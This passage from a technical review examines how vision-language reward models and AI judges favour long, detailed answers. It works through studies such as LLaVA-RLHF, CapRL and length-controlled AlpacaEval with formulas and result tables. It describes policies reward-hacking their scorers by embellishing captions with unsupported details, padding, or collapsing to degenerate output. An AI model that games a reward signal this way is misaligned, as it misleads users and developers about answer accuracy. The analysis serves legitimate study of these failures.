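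These differences make it unsafe to compare the failure rates in FOCUS with GPT-4o's 26 percent accuracy on Zou and colleagues' misleading pairs. The FOCUS judges are newer, but they also perform a different task, and in many FOCUS pairs the false answer is no more informative than the true one. RLHF-V may be a useful compromise, because its pairs contain natural errors and the corrected answers keep much of the original text. Researchers would still have to control for length, since the corrected answers are usually longer.

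## What models learn when trained against these scores

A judge that overrates detail can do more damage in training than on a leaderboard. If unsupported details raise the score on average, the policy will learn to write more of them.

### When an extra detail pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when this happens. Suppose the policy can add one more detail to an answer. The scorer adds a points for the detail, but takes off b points if the detail is false and the scorer notices. The detail is true with probability q, and the scorer notices a false one with probability p. The expected change in the score is

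$$a - b\,p\,(1-q)$$

so adding the detail pays when a is greater than b·p·(1−q).

Let a be 1, b be 3 and q be 0.6, which means the policy is wrong about four such details in ten. If the scorer notices 90 percent of false details, the expected change is −0.08, and the policy scores slightly higher by leaving the detail out. If the scorer notices only 30 percent, the change is +0.64, and training pushes the policy to include it.

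The second scorer would even reward a detail that is certain to be false, because the detail earns 1 point and loses only 0.9 on average (3 × 0.3). With the first scorer, adding a detail raises the expected score only if the policy is right about it more than 63 percent of the time.

A scorer with better vision notices more false details, but it still rewards statements that are true of almost any picture, such as "The scene has a calm atmosphere." Training can therefore produce embellished descriptions, which make specific claims that the image does not support, or generic descriptions of any length, which would fit many other images.

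The model leaves out a lot. Real scorers rate whole answers, so a tenth detail probably adds less to the score than the first. Training also usually penalizes drift from the starting policy, which limits how far the answers change.

### Coverage and correctness

An increase in length can't show whether a policy has learned to embellish, to pad or to describe more of the picture. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, define two measures that can. If F is the set of facts in the image and C the set of claims in the caption, then

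$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Suppose a picture contains 20 facts worth mentioning. A caption that makes four claims, all true, scores 20 percent on completeness and 100 percent on correctness. A caption that makes 20 claims, 14 of them true, scores 70 percent on both.

Nobody can list every fact in a picture, so Tang and colleagues estimate completeness from questions that several vision-language models write about the image. To estimate correctness, they split the caption into individual claims and have a judge model check each one. Many training studies report length, coverage or a judge's overall rating, but not correctness.

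### LLaVA-RLHF, an early case

The problem appeared in LLaVA-RLHF, which its developers describe as the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built the model on Vicuna, an open language model that is now long outdated, and collected 10,000 human comparisons to train a reward model. Annotators had to choose the answer with less hallucination, and to consider helpfulness only if both answers hallucinated equally.

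The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucination. A text-only version of GPT-4 graded both, although for MMHal-Bench it received the names of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer. MMBench is a multiple-choice test.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
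|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| The same, with added facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

With the larger reward model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the quality score by seven points but did not change the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking and say the policy wrote longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The scores fit that explanation, but they don't show that accuracy got worse.

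They responded by also giving the reward model five human-written captions for many of the images, so it could compare a claim with text as well as with the picture. They also penalised length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The hallucination score then rose from 1.8 to 2.1, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the two penalties.

In one example from Sun and colleagues, a question asks where a photograph was taken. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered that it was the Houston airport. Afterwards, it named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that a large sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. But their reference answer mentions only a slogan welcoming people to Houston, which doesn't identify the airport because the city has two major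 ones. Unless the sign also shows the airport's name, the trained model made that detail up.

In the other example, the models were asked for the gender of a motorcycle's rider, but the picture shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. The earlier model answered that the rider was a man. The trained model wrote several sentences, noting that the motorcycle was parked and that the image didn't give enough information. This answer is more accurate, but it still assumes there is a rider and ends with advice against making assumptions about people that would fit any photograph.

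### Length with and without a constraint

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) later measured length directly in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on public preference datasets and new pairs, many of them labelled by GPT-4o. They removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model would not learn to associate length with quality. They then trained a chat model against it, and repeated the training with a reward model built without this filter.

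The table compares results on four open-ended benchmarks where GPT-4o or a similar judge rates the answers. The last row uses best-of-n selection with n = 4.

| Model | Tokens per answer | WildVision | MIA | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| Trained with the constraint | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Trained without the constraint | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
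| Trained with the constraint, best of 4 | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

The figures of 274 and 361 tokens come from two separately trained models, not from one model before and after training. The model trained without the constraint gave 32 percent longer answers on WildVision, and all four of its scores were higher. Zang and colleagues attribute this to judges giving long answers higher scores, even when they contain unnecessary details. They kept the constraint because they cared more about users' experience than about benchmark scores.

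This experiment shows that changing the reward model's training pairs can make the policy's answers much longer, and that judges rate the longer answers higher. The comparison didn't measure hallucination, so it doesn't show that the longer answers were less faithful to the images. It also doesn't show that users would have liked them less. The extra 87 tokens could contain true details, false ones or padding.

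Length also explains only part of the gain in the judges' scores. The constrained model scored 37.1 points higher on WildVision than the starting model, and removing the constraint added only 1.6 more. Choosing the best of four answers raised the scores about as much as removing the constraint, but added only nine tokens. Zang and colleagues conclude that the selected answers were better, and they may be right. However, GPT-4o helped label the reward model's training data and probably also graded the benchmarks, so the reward model and the benchmark judge may share preferences unrelated to length.

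The gains were smaller on benchmarks with an answer key. On nine of them, covering general knowledge, mathematics, charts and text in images, the constrained model did better than the starting model on five and worse on four, with an average gain of 0.7 points. So while the WildVision score doubled, the model's ability to read images improved little, at least as far as short answers can measure it. This is not a failure, because the training aimed to improve conversation without harming these skills.

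The reward model was least accurate where the policy could most easily exploit it. On VL-RewardBench, it chose the right answer in 84.7 percent of general pairs but only 62.5 percent of pairs that test for hallucination. On RM-Bench, a text-only test, it scored 87.5 percent when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 47.4 percent when the correct answer had the plainer one. The length constraint had not removed its preference for elaborate writing, so even the 274-token answers came from training against a reward model with that preference.

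### Preference optimization without the image

Direct preference optimization uses no scorer during training, but the policy can still learn a text-only shortcut from the pairs. The loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^{+}\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(a^{+}\mid v,q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^{-}\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(a^{-}\mid v,q)}\right)$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the frozen starting copy, and β controls how strongly the training holds the policy to that copy. As with the loss for reward models, a pattern in the wording is enough to lower this one, whatever the image v shows.

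In *mDPO* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained one model on preference pairs with images and another on the same pairs with the images removed, and the two performed about equally well. The researchers call this problem unconditional preference, because the policy learns to prefer one kind of answer whatever the picture shows.

The comparison shows that preference training taught the policy little that depended on the picture. The finished model may still use pictures when it answers questions, because the policy had learned to interpret images before that training began. The finding is less surprising given Li and colleagues' result that a reward model can identify the preferred answer in most pairs from the wording alone.

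### Selecting the best of 64 answers

With best-of-n selection, the risk from a scorer's mistakes grows quickly with n. Suppose one answer in ten contains an embellishment that the scorer badly overrates. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 34 percent with four candidates and 99.9 percent with 64.

Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used each of their three ordinary reward models to choose the best. GPT-4o then graded the chosen answers on three benchmarks. MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge is also given the image.

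| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

Two of the reward models made some results worse than no selection. The one trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and the one trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5. But POVID's reward model raised the MM-Vet score, and all three raised the score for avoiding hallucination, even though they relied on text-only shortcuts. The reward models that Li and colleagues trained to depend less on these shortcuts did better in all nine comparisons.

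In POVID, extra description marks the rejected answer, so the reward model probably selected sparser answers. Those would contain fewer false claims but also be less helpful, and LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness. This is a plausible explanation for POVID's results, but it remains a guess without the lengths of the selected answers. It also doesn't explain why the same selection improved MM-Vet, which tests a wide range of visual skills.

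Training on VLFeedback produced the largest gains on all three benchmarks, but these gains also call for some caution because GPT-4V labelled the dataset and GPT-4o, its successor, graded the results. If the two models prefer the same kind of answer, the scores would rise without much improvement in accuracy.

### Captions trained on two biased scorers

Captioning gives the clearest evidence that a policy follows its scorer's bias, whichever way the bias runs. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to write detailed captions. They used UnifiedReward-2.0, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, to score captions in one run and the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, acting as a judge, in another.

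Training against UnifiedReward shortened the captions until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues suggest that this reward model had learned from the short captions used to train image generators, which usually mention just the main objects. Training against the Qwen judge made the captions grow into long passages that had little to do with the image.

The training method helps explain how a bias can take over. The policy writes several captions for the same image, and the method compares each caption's reward with the rest of the group:

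$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Captions with a positive value become more probable. Suppose four captions are equally accurate, but the scorer slightly prefers longer ones and scores the four at 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. The longest caption gets a value of 1.34, the same as if the scores had been 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Even a slight preference for length therefore has a strong effect when the scorer detects no other difference between the captions.

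Xing and colleagues measured how much information the captions contained by giving them to a text-only language model and having it answer benchmark questions about the images. The third trained model in the table used their own reward, which works similarly. The first column of numbers is the average over eleven benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Average | ChartQA | InfoVQA | WeMath | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
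| No further training | 39.9 | 65.6 | 40.2 | 54.4 | 64.1 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 38.4 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 71.4 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Correct answers from the caption | 48.3 | 80.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |

The model trained against the Qwen judge did better than the untrained one, even though its captions went off topic. It gained most on charts and infographics, where a longer caption can include more labels and numbers. It gained only 0.4 points on SEED, which includes many ordinary photographs. So the judge's preference for longer captions made them more informative as well as more rambling.

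These figures can't show how many false details the captions contained, because a false statement lowers the score only if a question is about it. The irrelevant passages might have been embellishment or harmless filler, and the table would look much the same either way.

The scores for the model trained against UnifiedReward probably come from before its final collapse, because captions that consist only of ":description" could not help a language model answer 54.9 percent of ChartQA's questions. If so, the model's average of 38.4 understates how badly the training ended.

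Xing and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are fundamentally unreliable as reward judges. This goes further than their evidence, because both of their scorers were small models from 2025, and one was no more capable than the policy it judged. A stronger judge would probably recognise that ":description" is not a caption. It is less certain to catch a false detail in a fluent paragraph, because the large judges of early 2026 often missed such errors in Khan and colleagues' tests.

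*Re³Cap* (2026) describes a similar problem with an older kind of reward. Several methods train captioning models on a score from CLIP or a related model, which measures how well a text matches an image overall. According to the paper, this encourages more detailed captions but remains open to reward hacking, because the scoring models are poor at judging how the parts of a description fit together. Such a model might score "a red cup on a blue table" and "a blue cup on a red table" almost equally for the same image. This weakness is a reason to expect false details in the captions, but the argument doesn't measure how often they occur.

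### Captions trained to answer questions

Xing and colleagues propose a reward based on questions about the image rather than a model's rating of the caption. A text-only language model reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and the reward is the share it gets right. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the questions, and a filter keeps only those that a smaller model can answer with the image but not without it.

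This reward greatly improved coverage. The trained 3-billion-parameter model matched Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average score in the test above. The test is biased towards this model because the training reward and the test both depend on a small Qwen language model answering questions from the caption. In a more independent check, Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on the same images with either the original captions or captions from their model. The average over twelve benchmarks was 56.7 with the original captions and 58.7 with their model's captions.

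A caption can have good coverage without being accurate throughout, however, and the reward encourages guessing. Suppose a question has four options and concerns a detail that the policy may get wrong. If the caption omits the detail, the language model guesses and is right 25 percent of the time. If the caption includes it, assume that the language model is right when the detail is true and wrong when it is false. Including the detail then raises the expected reward whenever the detail is more than 25 percent likely to be true. At 30 percent, for example, including it raises the expected reward even though the detail will usually be false. If no question concerns the detail, a false claim doesn't lower the reward.

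Tang and colleagues report such a decline in one training run, where the reward kept rising while the correctness of the captions fell markedly in the later stages. They suggest that the captions answered the questions but added hallucinated details that no question covered. Their evidence of lost fidelity is stronger than that of the other studies because they measured correctness during training instead of inferring it from length. However, a model checked the captions, so the measured size of the fall depends on how well that model could judge individual claims.

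A judge's preference for detail also can't explain the decline, because the criticised reward is given for correct answers to questions. So rewarding coverage alone can be enough to produce hallucination.

An AI judge may not penalize the result. Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge to compare captions from several models with those of three rival models, on a scale where zero means as many wins as losses. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored −6.9 before training on the question-answering reward and 17.6 after it. The better coverage may well deserve the higher score, but a developer could not tell from that score alone whether correctness had fallen.

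Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extend the method to video in *CapRL++*. They warn that a policy may also exploit this reward by writing extremely long or repetitive text to improve its chances of covering the answers, so they reduce the reward for captions of more than 2,048 tokens.

### Short and vague captions

A reward for correctness alone would create the opposite problem. Suppose a policy assigns a 99 percent probability to a picture showing a vehicle, 90 percent to the vehicle being a van and 50 percent to it being a delivery van from the 1960s. A caption that makes all three claims has an expected correctness of about 80 percent, while a caption that makes only the first has 99 percent. The policy would therefore learn to make only its safest claim.

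In the earlier model of a single detail, this corresponds to setting *a* to zero. An extra detail can then lose points but never earn any, and a more visually accurate scorer only strengthens the incentive to leave the detail out.

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in their own benchmark, MMHal-Bench. They warned that short or evasive answers can score well on it and recommended using it together with LLaVA-Bench. The collapse to ":description" looks like an extreme case, but it does not directly test whether a pure correctness reward leads to vague captions, because UnifiedReward seems to have favoured short captions, not accurate ones. That claim is therefore an inference from how the reward works.

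Tang and colleagues combine the two measures in one reward, with weight α on completeness and 1 − α on correctness. The value of α determines how readily the policy guesses. The earlier caption made 20 claims, 14 of them true, about a picture with 20 facts. If the scorer measures both quantities perfectly and the weights are equal, adding a claim about a new fact raises the expected reward when that claim has more than a 34 percent chance of being true. With the same scorer and an α of 0.2, the chance must be more than 55 percent.

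## Trials of length and style controls

Length is easy to measure, so many attempts to correct scorers start there. Developers can control length in the training pairs, the reward, the answers a judge receives, the judge's instructions or the final ranking. None of these controls uses the image, so they can reduce hallucinated detail only to the extent that longer answers contain more false details.

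### Balancing the training pairs

A reward model cannot learn to favour longer answers if the preferred and rejected answers it trains on are equally long. When Zang and colleagues applied a length constraint to InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, the policy's answers became shorter, but the reward model still preferred elaborate writing. Li and colleagues' text-only models also stayed accurate on test pairs balanced for length, so balancing length does not remove other shortcuts.

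Efforts to remove a preference for length can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on text-only school maths problems, chosen because a correct solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that is neutral about length should prefer the wordier correct solution to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the original correct solution to the incorrect one.

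An older reward model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the ordinary solutions but often chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Something similar can happen with images, since Li and colleagues' POVID reward model also penalised extra description.

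### Removing a length signal inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged h, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into a score, over the wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then replaced h with

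$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which has no component along p, so the last layer can no longer use that signal.

On RewardBench 2, a general test of text reward models, the correction cut the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. For one newer model, Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as it should if the model had been penalising wordiness. The correction changed accuracy only slightly. The average across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent on RewardBench 2, but average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent when the corrected models chose the best of 64 maths solutions.

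The same study isolates the effect of confident tone, which the image experiments did not. Fein and colleagues changed answers only by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. Removing a hedging direction from h reduced both effects.

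The calculation would also work on a reward model for images if its last layer is linear, as in Li and colleagues' models. Choosing the examples that define p would be harder. A maths solution can become wordier without making new claims, but a caption usually grows by describing more of the picture. A direction based on long and short captions could therefore mix wordiness with coverage, in which case removing it would make the scorer worse at rewarding coverage. It would be safer to use captions padded with filler as the long examples.

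### Charging for length

A developer can instead subtract a penalty for each word or token from the reward. Sun and colleagues did this in LLaVA-RLHF along with other changes, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

A length penalty removes true details as well as false ones because it depends only on the number of words. Suppose a policy describes a photograph of a shop front, and the developer subtracts 0.1 points per word. The scorer adds 1 point for each detail and subtracts 3 if it detects that the detail is false. It detects only one false detail in ten, so a false detail earns 0.7 points on average before the length penalty.

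| Possible sentence | True? | Words | Average score | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card in the window says the shop is closed on Mondays. | Yes | 12 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| A red bicycle leans against the wall. | Yes | 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| A cat sleeps on the step. | No | 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

All three sentences raise the reward when there is no length penalty. With the penalty, the policy drops the true sentence about the card and keeps the false one about the cat. This shortens the caption from 25 words to 13, but the share of its claims that are true falls from two-thirds to a half. Only the scorer's check of the picture favours true details, and its 0.3 points don't make up for the extra 0.6 points that the longer card sentence loses to the penalty. A penalty of 0.13 per word would remove the cat sentence and keep the one about the bicycle, but a penalty of 0.15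 would remove both.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a length charge in real training, again on text alone. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, with the reward

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where R is the score from a Skywork reward model, n is the number of tokens, and λ is 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times.

As the length penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56 to 41 percent on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to factual questions. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy and confidence did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the decline.

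Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that suppressing one bias (here, length) redirects training towards another (confidence). Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score them poorly anyway. At λ = 8, dropping a twelve-token hedge reduces the length penalty by about one point. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the penalty directly removed both hedges and useful reasoning. In either case, a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the training successful.

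Another of their experiments shows a problem with corrections calculated over a whole dataset. They re-tested a published method that adjusts rewards for their overall relationship with length. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval questions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same question, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same question, so the correlation within questions is the one that matters there.

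Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show that a correction has worked. In their proof, the same corrected reward model helps one starting policy and harms another, even though every measurement on the fixed set is identical. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, then measuring correctness and other biases as well as length. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the necessary measurements.

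Neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested images, so their results do not show how much a length penalty would increase or reduce hallucinated detail. They are still a good reason to measure it.

### Equalising the answers before judging

Zou and colleagues ran the most direct test with images. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with filler, kept the pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words, and measured informativeness bias again. The table gives the results in percentage points.

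| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After | VL-RewardBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, 76 percent of GPT-4o's bias and 83 percent of Gemini-2.5-Flash's remained after controlling for length. LLaVA-1.6-34B's bias fell the most, but 61 percent of it remained. So a preference for longer text cannot explain most of the bias.

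The exact size of the fall is less certain because the figures from before the change cover the whole benchmark, while those from after it cover only the pairs that passed the five-word limit. The difference in samples could account for part of the fall.

Padding also affects how well an answer reads. The less informative answer is usually the shorter one, so GPT-4o would mostly have padded that answer, which is the correct one in misleading pairs and the wrong one in aligned pairs. A judge that dislikes repetition would therefore choose the more informative answer more often in both groups, and its remaining bias would look too large. A judge that likes padding, as some did in Lee and colleagues' test, would do the opposite, and its remaining bias would look too small.

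### Is informativeness the root of length bias?

Zou and colleagues conclude from the table that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. This is plausible because longer answers tend to say more, so a judge that rewards only information will also seem to favour length.

Suppose that the longer answer is the more informative one in 80 percent of pairs, and that people favour neither length nor detail. A judge with an informativeness bias of 59 points that ignored length completely would then show a length bias of

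$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times 59 \approx 35$$

points. GPT-4o's actual length bias was 32.9 points. The 80 percent is an invented figure, but it shows that a length bias this large could be a by-product.

However, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell by 14 points when answer lengths were equalised, which should not happen if a judge ignores length. GPT-4o may favour length itself. The padding may also have made the shorter answers seem more informative, or the change of sample may have lowered the figure.

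The experiment supports a narrower claim, that informativeness bias is not just length bias. Testing which bias causes the other requires the reverse experiment, such as Lee and colleagues' padding test, in which the two answers differ only in length. Some judges in that test strongly preferred the padded answer, so a preference for information can't be the only cause of their length bias.

A judge that fails to check the image might also develop both biases, toward informative answers and toward long ones. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the question before judging, its informativeness bias fell by 10.1 points and its length bias by 16.0. It would be odd for the length bias to fall more if informativeness caused all of it.

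### Telling the judge to ignore length

An instruction to ignore length is easy to add, though the widely used 2023 judging prompt also contains a competing request for detail. Zou and colleagues infer from the equalisation experiment that such instructions are insufficient. Some bias remained when the lengths were equal, and a judge that followed the instruction perfectly would presumably keep it. This inference is sound for informativeness bias, but it doesn't establish how much an instruction reduces length bias itself. A researcher could measure that by running the same judge on the same pairs with and without the instruction.

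### Adjusting leaderboard scores

An organiser can also leave the verdicts alone and adjust the ranking. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, a text leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of late 2023, compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit the regression

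$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here m is the model under test and b is the baseline. The θ terms represent each model's general strength. In the next term, for length, ℓ is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the effect of length on verdicts about model m. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

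They tested the adjustment by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Model | Score | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

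The control removed most of the swing for GPT-4 Turbo but less of it for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer written to be as short as possible can leave out useful information.

The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the votes on Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had overvalued length compared with the voters. But LMSYS later found that voters favour longer answers too, so the increase doesn't establish that the controlled score gives length the right weight.

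A developer could try to exploit the adjustment by truncating the answers on which a model does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and raise the model's adjusted score to compensate. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model's strength first.

The method also needs each model to produce some relatively long and some relatively short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model's answers average 200 words longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 50, the tanh term is close to 1 for nearly every instruction. The regression then cannot separate the effect of length from the model's strength, and the penalty on φ biases it towards attributing the advantage to strength. A model that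 always writes long answers could therefore keep much of the benefit of their length.

Chatbot Arena applies a similar adjustment to human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran the site, asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. A later version, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controls for an answer's emotional tone and number of emojis.

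This style control uses the regression that Chou and colleagues applied to votes on images. It gives each style feature a weight γ and ranks models by their strengths β after accounting for style. The regression uses one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each. A model that always writes long answers is therefore less of a problem, because votes on other models help estimate the effect of length. But the method assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whichever models are compared.

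Chou and colleagues' weights allow an estimate of how such a control would change an image leaderboard. One unit of β equals about 174 Elo points. A model whose captions were consistently one unit of normalised length longer than its rivals' would therefore gain about 80 points (0.46 × 174) from length alone. The same difference in length would add about 47 points across all image questions and 30 points on questions that ask the model to identify something. A length control would remove these points, so it could reorder closely ranked models, especially on captioning.

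It is less clear whether this should happen, because the regression removes the average appeal of length, including any part that comes from good coverage. Arena's developers (Arena is the site's current name) describe their control for emotional tone as observational and warn that tone may be linked to the quality of an answer. The same warning applies to length. Neither regression has a term for visual fidelity, so neither would penalize a model that invents details without writing more than its rivals.

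### Does length inflate the measured quality of vision-language models?

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* studies the models that write the answers. DatologyAI trained pairs of vision-language models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same base model and training method, but one was trained on a public dataset and the other on DatologyAI's selection of that data, which favours short, correct answers.

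DatologyAI then compared about a million responses across 18 benchmarks, using a regression that holds benchmark, model size and response length constant. At equal length, the models trained on selected data were correct 17.6 percentage points more often (95 percent confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8). The gap was 16.7 points for the smallest models, 15.6 for the middle pair and 21.2 for the largest. Without the length control, the overall gap was 17.1 points.

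Length therefore had almost no effect on this comparison. But most of these benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, so elaborate answers don't score higher. The result provides little evidence about benchmarks where a judge rates open-ended answers, which is where a preference for detail would matter.

DatologyAI also claims that wordiness without reasoning never improves accuracy, because the wordier models trained on the public data never beat their counterparts in any benchmark category. But those models were trained on different data, which may explain their lower accuracy. Showing that the extra words were useless would require varying the length of one model's answers without changing its training.

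The captions are more relevant to hallucinated detail. For the pair with 2 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each caption's claims with three human-written reference captions. A separate test measured coverage, the share of the image's listed features that the captions mentioned.

| Measure | Selected data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 993 | 2,449 |
| Claims supported by the references | 83.3% | 81.5% |
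| Unsupported claims per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Coverage | 63.0% | 62.4% |

The shorter captions had 59 percent less text but only 19 percent fewer unsupported claims. That works out to 2.0 unsupported claims per thousand characters, compared with 1.0 for the longer captions. DatologyAI nevertheless describes the two models' accuracy per character as essentially the same.

Counting by character is misleading here, though. If both rows about claims come from the same check, the short captions contained about 12 checkable claims each and the long ones about 13, so most of the additional 1,456 characters apparently made no claim that the references could confirm or contradict. A length penalty might remove mostly filler from captions like these, but the shop-front example had no filler to cut because every sentence included a detail.

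Length and coverage did rise together in a comparison with Qwen3.5, a family of Alibaba models that write out their reasoning. At 2 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 scored 80.3 percent on coverage, and DatologyAI's model scored 67.2 percent. But only 79.9 percent of Qwen3.5's captions had at least 70 percent of their claims supported, compared with 90.1 percent of DatologyAI's. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5's lead in coverage shrank to 6.7 points, and its deficit on the supported-claims measure shrank to 3.2 points. The models differ in much more than length, so the comparison can't show that length caused either gap.

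The largest pair also illustrates the problem with length-controlled scores. The median response length was 3 tokens for DatologyAI's model and 626 for Qwen3.5. Only 2.2 percent of Qwen3.5's responses fell within the other model's usual length range, so DatologyAI left this pair out of its length-controlled comparisons.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding about length. DatologyAI also tried a simpler check that counts how many of a caption's content words appear in the references. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 ranked last of 14 models in accuracy on this check, at 31 percent, but first when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, at 88 percent. Its captions averaged more than 5,000 characters and included passages of reasoning, whose words the simpler check counted as unsupported. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored those passages, but it was not given the images either, so a true detail missing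 from all three reference captions could still count as a hallucination.

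## Trials of methods that make the scorer check the image

Length controls do not make a scorer check the image. Researchers have tried four ways to do that: reweighting a reward model's training pairs, having a judge correct the answers before comparing them, training a judge on answers with deliberate visual errors, and telling a judge to inspect each input.

### Giving more weight to pairs that wording cannot settle

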